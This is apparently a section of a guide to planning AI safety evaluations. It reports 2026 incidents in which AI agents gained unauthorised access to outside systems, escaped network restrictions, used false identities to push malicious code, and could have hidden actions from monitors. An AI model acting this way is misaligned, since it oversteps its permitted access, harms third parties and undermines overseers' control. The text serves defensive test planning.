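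After an incident, the planner also has to decide how far to raise the estimated likelihood. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 90% chance that a given kind of accident happens in 1% of years and a 10% chance that it happens in 20% of years. The average is 2.9% a year. If an accident happens in the first year, the chance that the higher rate is correct rises from 10% to 69%, and the average rises to about 14%, so one accident can justify a nearly fivefold increase. This calculation applies to accidents in the planner's own system. An accident at one of 500 similar companies is much weaker evidence about the rate, though it may reveal a path to harm that the planner had not listed.

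### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers had to revise their plans because AI agents reached real computer systems during tests. Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations after an outside company misconfigured a test environment. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, which also followed an outside tester's mistake, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

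The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access. It found that they took 19 actions outside the permitted scope, spread across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to influence the person in charge. The institute found no evidence of resulting damage.

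A rate depends heavily on what the planner counts. The institute saw unauthorised actions in 8% of runs, while Anthropic found about two incidents per 100,000 runs. But Anthropic's incidents also required a configuration error. To estimate how often a model takes unauthorised actions when it has internet access, a planner should count only the runs in which it had access.

CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly stopped its own. It resumed both after adding an automatic monitor that blocks an agent's attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or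 better monitoring (OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

Anthropic now asks outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards to cut off internet access by default, check the configuration before each test, state which actions are allowed, and watch the model in real time. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* dates the start of that move to early April, before the summer's incidents, so it was not a response to them.

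Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The most important change for a planner is that Anthropic has since added evaluations aimed directly at this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that no agent can solve within the rules. This is a sound way to revise a plan after an incident because the new tests target the tendency that the earlier ones missed. Anthropic adds that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

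OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring software detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. A safeguard evaluation that measured only detection would have given OpenAI a good result, so the evaluation also has to measure how quickly people act on an alert.

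OpenAI then found earlier cases. It had treated some alerts as failed attempts because the agent had not obtained the information it was searching for, even though it had contacted outside services.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training without internet access on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

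These incidents mean that the burden of a test should include the harm it might cause. The imperfect test for risk B was worth $6.3 million to the developer. If running it also had a 1% chance of causing $50 million of damage to outsiders, its value to society would be $500,000 lower. At a 13% chance, the test would not be worth running. Removing a model's safeguards and giving it internet access makes a test more realistic but also more likely to cause harm. A planner can often use a simulated internet instead, although a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently.

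Stopping tests also has drawbacks. During Anthropic's pause, outsiders could not run cybersecurity evaluations on its unreleased models. A developer that pauses testing should list the evaluations it misses and complete the important ones before release.

### Signs of a wrong ranking

A planner who tests whatever is easy to measure may produce impressive statistics. The Department of Labor OIG (2012), the department's internal watchdog, found that OSHA measured its programme's results mainly by inspections completed and citations issued, which don't show whether workers were safer. Conversable Economist describes a similar problem at the US tax agency, which audits many low-income people because their errors are easy to prove. If ten audits of people with incomes above $10 million found nine correct returns and one that owed $500,000, the success rate would look poor, but the agency would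 collect far more money than from ten audits of low-income people.

Effort in an AI testing plan may be poorly allocated if the plan has many similar question sets, its reports count tests instead of decisions, or some high-ranked scenarios have no test. A reviewer can compare each scenario's share of the effort with its share of the expected loss. The planner should be able to explain any mismatch, which may be justified if testing a large risk would not change any decision.

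Poor record-keeping can make untested uses look safe. If a summary colours failures red and everything else green, a use nobody examined looks the same as one that passed 300 runs. OpenAI's misread alerts involved a similar error, because missing information was taken as reassuring. The records should distinguish uses that passed, failed, gave an unclear result or were not tested, and show the date and model version for each result.

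When planners set priorities by publicity, the ranking changes soon after a news story even though the estimates have not changed. A reviewer can compare the dates of changes to the plan with the dates of incidents and headlines, then ask which estimate the planner revised and why. An incident in the news can be a good reason to act if it reveals a new path to harm. Anthropic could point to a specific behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. The planner should leave the ranking alone if the news coverage is the only reason to change it.

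Someone other than the planner should look for these signs at least once a year and after every serious incident. The reviewer needs the forecasts, the incident records, the results from the random reserve and the full list of scenarios, including those the planner dropped. The reviewer starts with the untested scenarios, chooses the few that seem hardest to justify leaving out, and asks the planner to test them or explain in writing why not.

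The reviewer also has to check that repairs happen. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Until someone verifies them, a planner should rank those weaknesses as if they were still open.
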